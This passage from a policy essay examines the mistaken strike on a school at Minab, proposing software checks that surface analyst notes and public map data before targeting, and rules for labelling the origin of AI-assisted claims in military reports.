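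Several important facts remain unknown, including whether anyone requested target vetting for Minab, an optional step under US targeting rules in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. In May, the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July, members of Congress were demanding its findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In September, officials told Bloomberg the report had been almost complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation.

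### How software could have found the warning

Most of what was missing at Minab is a job for ordinary code. If the two systems had been connected, a program could have looked up every analyst's note about a location before showing the target:

```
record = target_database[site]
notes  = analyst_notes(near=record.location, status="open")

if notes:
    flag("Unresolved notes about this site", notes)
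if years_since(record.evidence_date) > 1:
    flag("Evidence is more than a year old")
if public_map(record.location) in ("school", "hospital"):
    flag("Public map shows a protected building")
```

The first check finds a note by matching its coordinates, without interpreting the text, and keeps showing it until somebody marks it as resolved. The third check compares targets with public services such as Google Maps, as targeting experts suggested in the Los Angeles Times report. Public maps contain mistakes, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school, so a person should decide any case where there is a mismatch.

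A language model is useful when there are too many notes to read, or when their wording is indirect. Suppose an analyst wrote, "New wall and separate gate. Pitch marked out on the east side." A search for "school" would miss this note, but a model could well flag that the building may no longer be military. It could then move the note to the top of the list and show it verbatim beside the database entry.

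Such a model would miss some notes and raise false alarms about others. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sites have changed their use, and the model detects 90% of these changes but also wrongly flags 5% of the unchanged sites. It would flag nine sites correctly and about 50 wrongly. At half an hour each, checking all 59 would take about 30 hours, or three hours for a team of ten. That is a short delay to protect nine sites that might otherwise be struck by mistake. The model would miss the tenth, so the lack of a flag could not serve as clearance. The model also should not be able to change the database entry, since it could mislabel a barracks as a school or a school as a barracks.

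None of this would have worked without connecting the systems. Even a better model inside Maven could not have used the note, because Maven never received it. Connecting databases is slow, as the delays to MARS show, but it would have helped even without any AI.

### Rules for checking AI-assisted reports

Schuler summarises the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which require military AI systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and personnel to use appropriate judgement. Officials traced the ship report to a chatbot, but only after aircraft had taken off. The traceability principle would be more useful if it required the origin of a claim to be visible to its first reader.

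CNN found no single standard for verifying AI output across the military and intelligence agencies. Different organisations use different tools, orders and safety standards. Its sources also said that similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive, and that no joint guidelines existed for catching AI mistakes when selecting targets. Individual commands may have stricter rules, but a report that circulates across the whole military will reach readers who don't know which rules its writer followed.

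The military's use of AI is growing quickly. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models at every classification level. In March, according to Livingstone, the Pentagon made Maven an official long-term programme and pushed for all branches of the military to adopt it by September.

Labeling each claim would be more informative than labeling every report that involved AI. "Chatbot's inference from the manifest and one intercepted message; no analyst has confirmed it" gives a commander a reason to wait, while "AI-assisted" could mean that a model had corrected the punctuation. Labeling every report would be the simplest rule, and it would have helped with the ship, because commanders might have asked about the cargo sooner. But if most personnel use AI for spelling, translation or layout, most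 reports will carry the label, and readers will stop noticing it. The full audit record can stay out of the main text, as with police reports, as long as the reader can open it.

A rule that covered only AI-generated text would not have caught the error in the entry for Minab, which came from a database that people mostly fill in by hand. To catch that kind of error, a report needs to include the date and source of each fact that could rule out a strike, along with any note that disputes it, whether a person, a program or a model supplied the fact.
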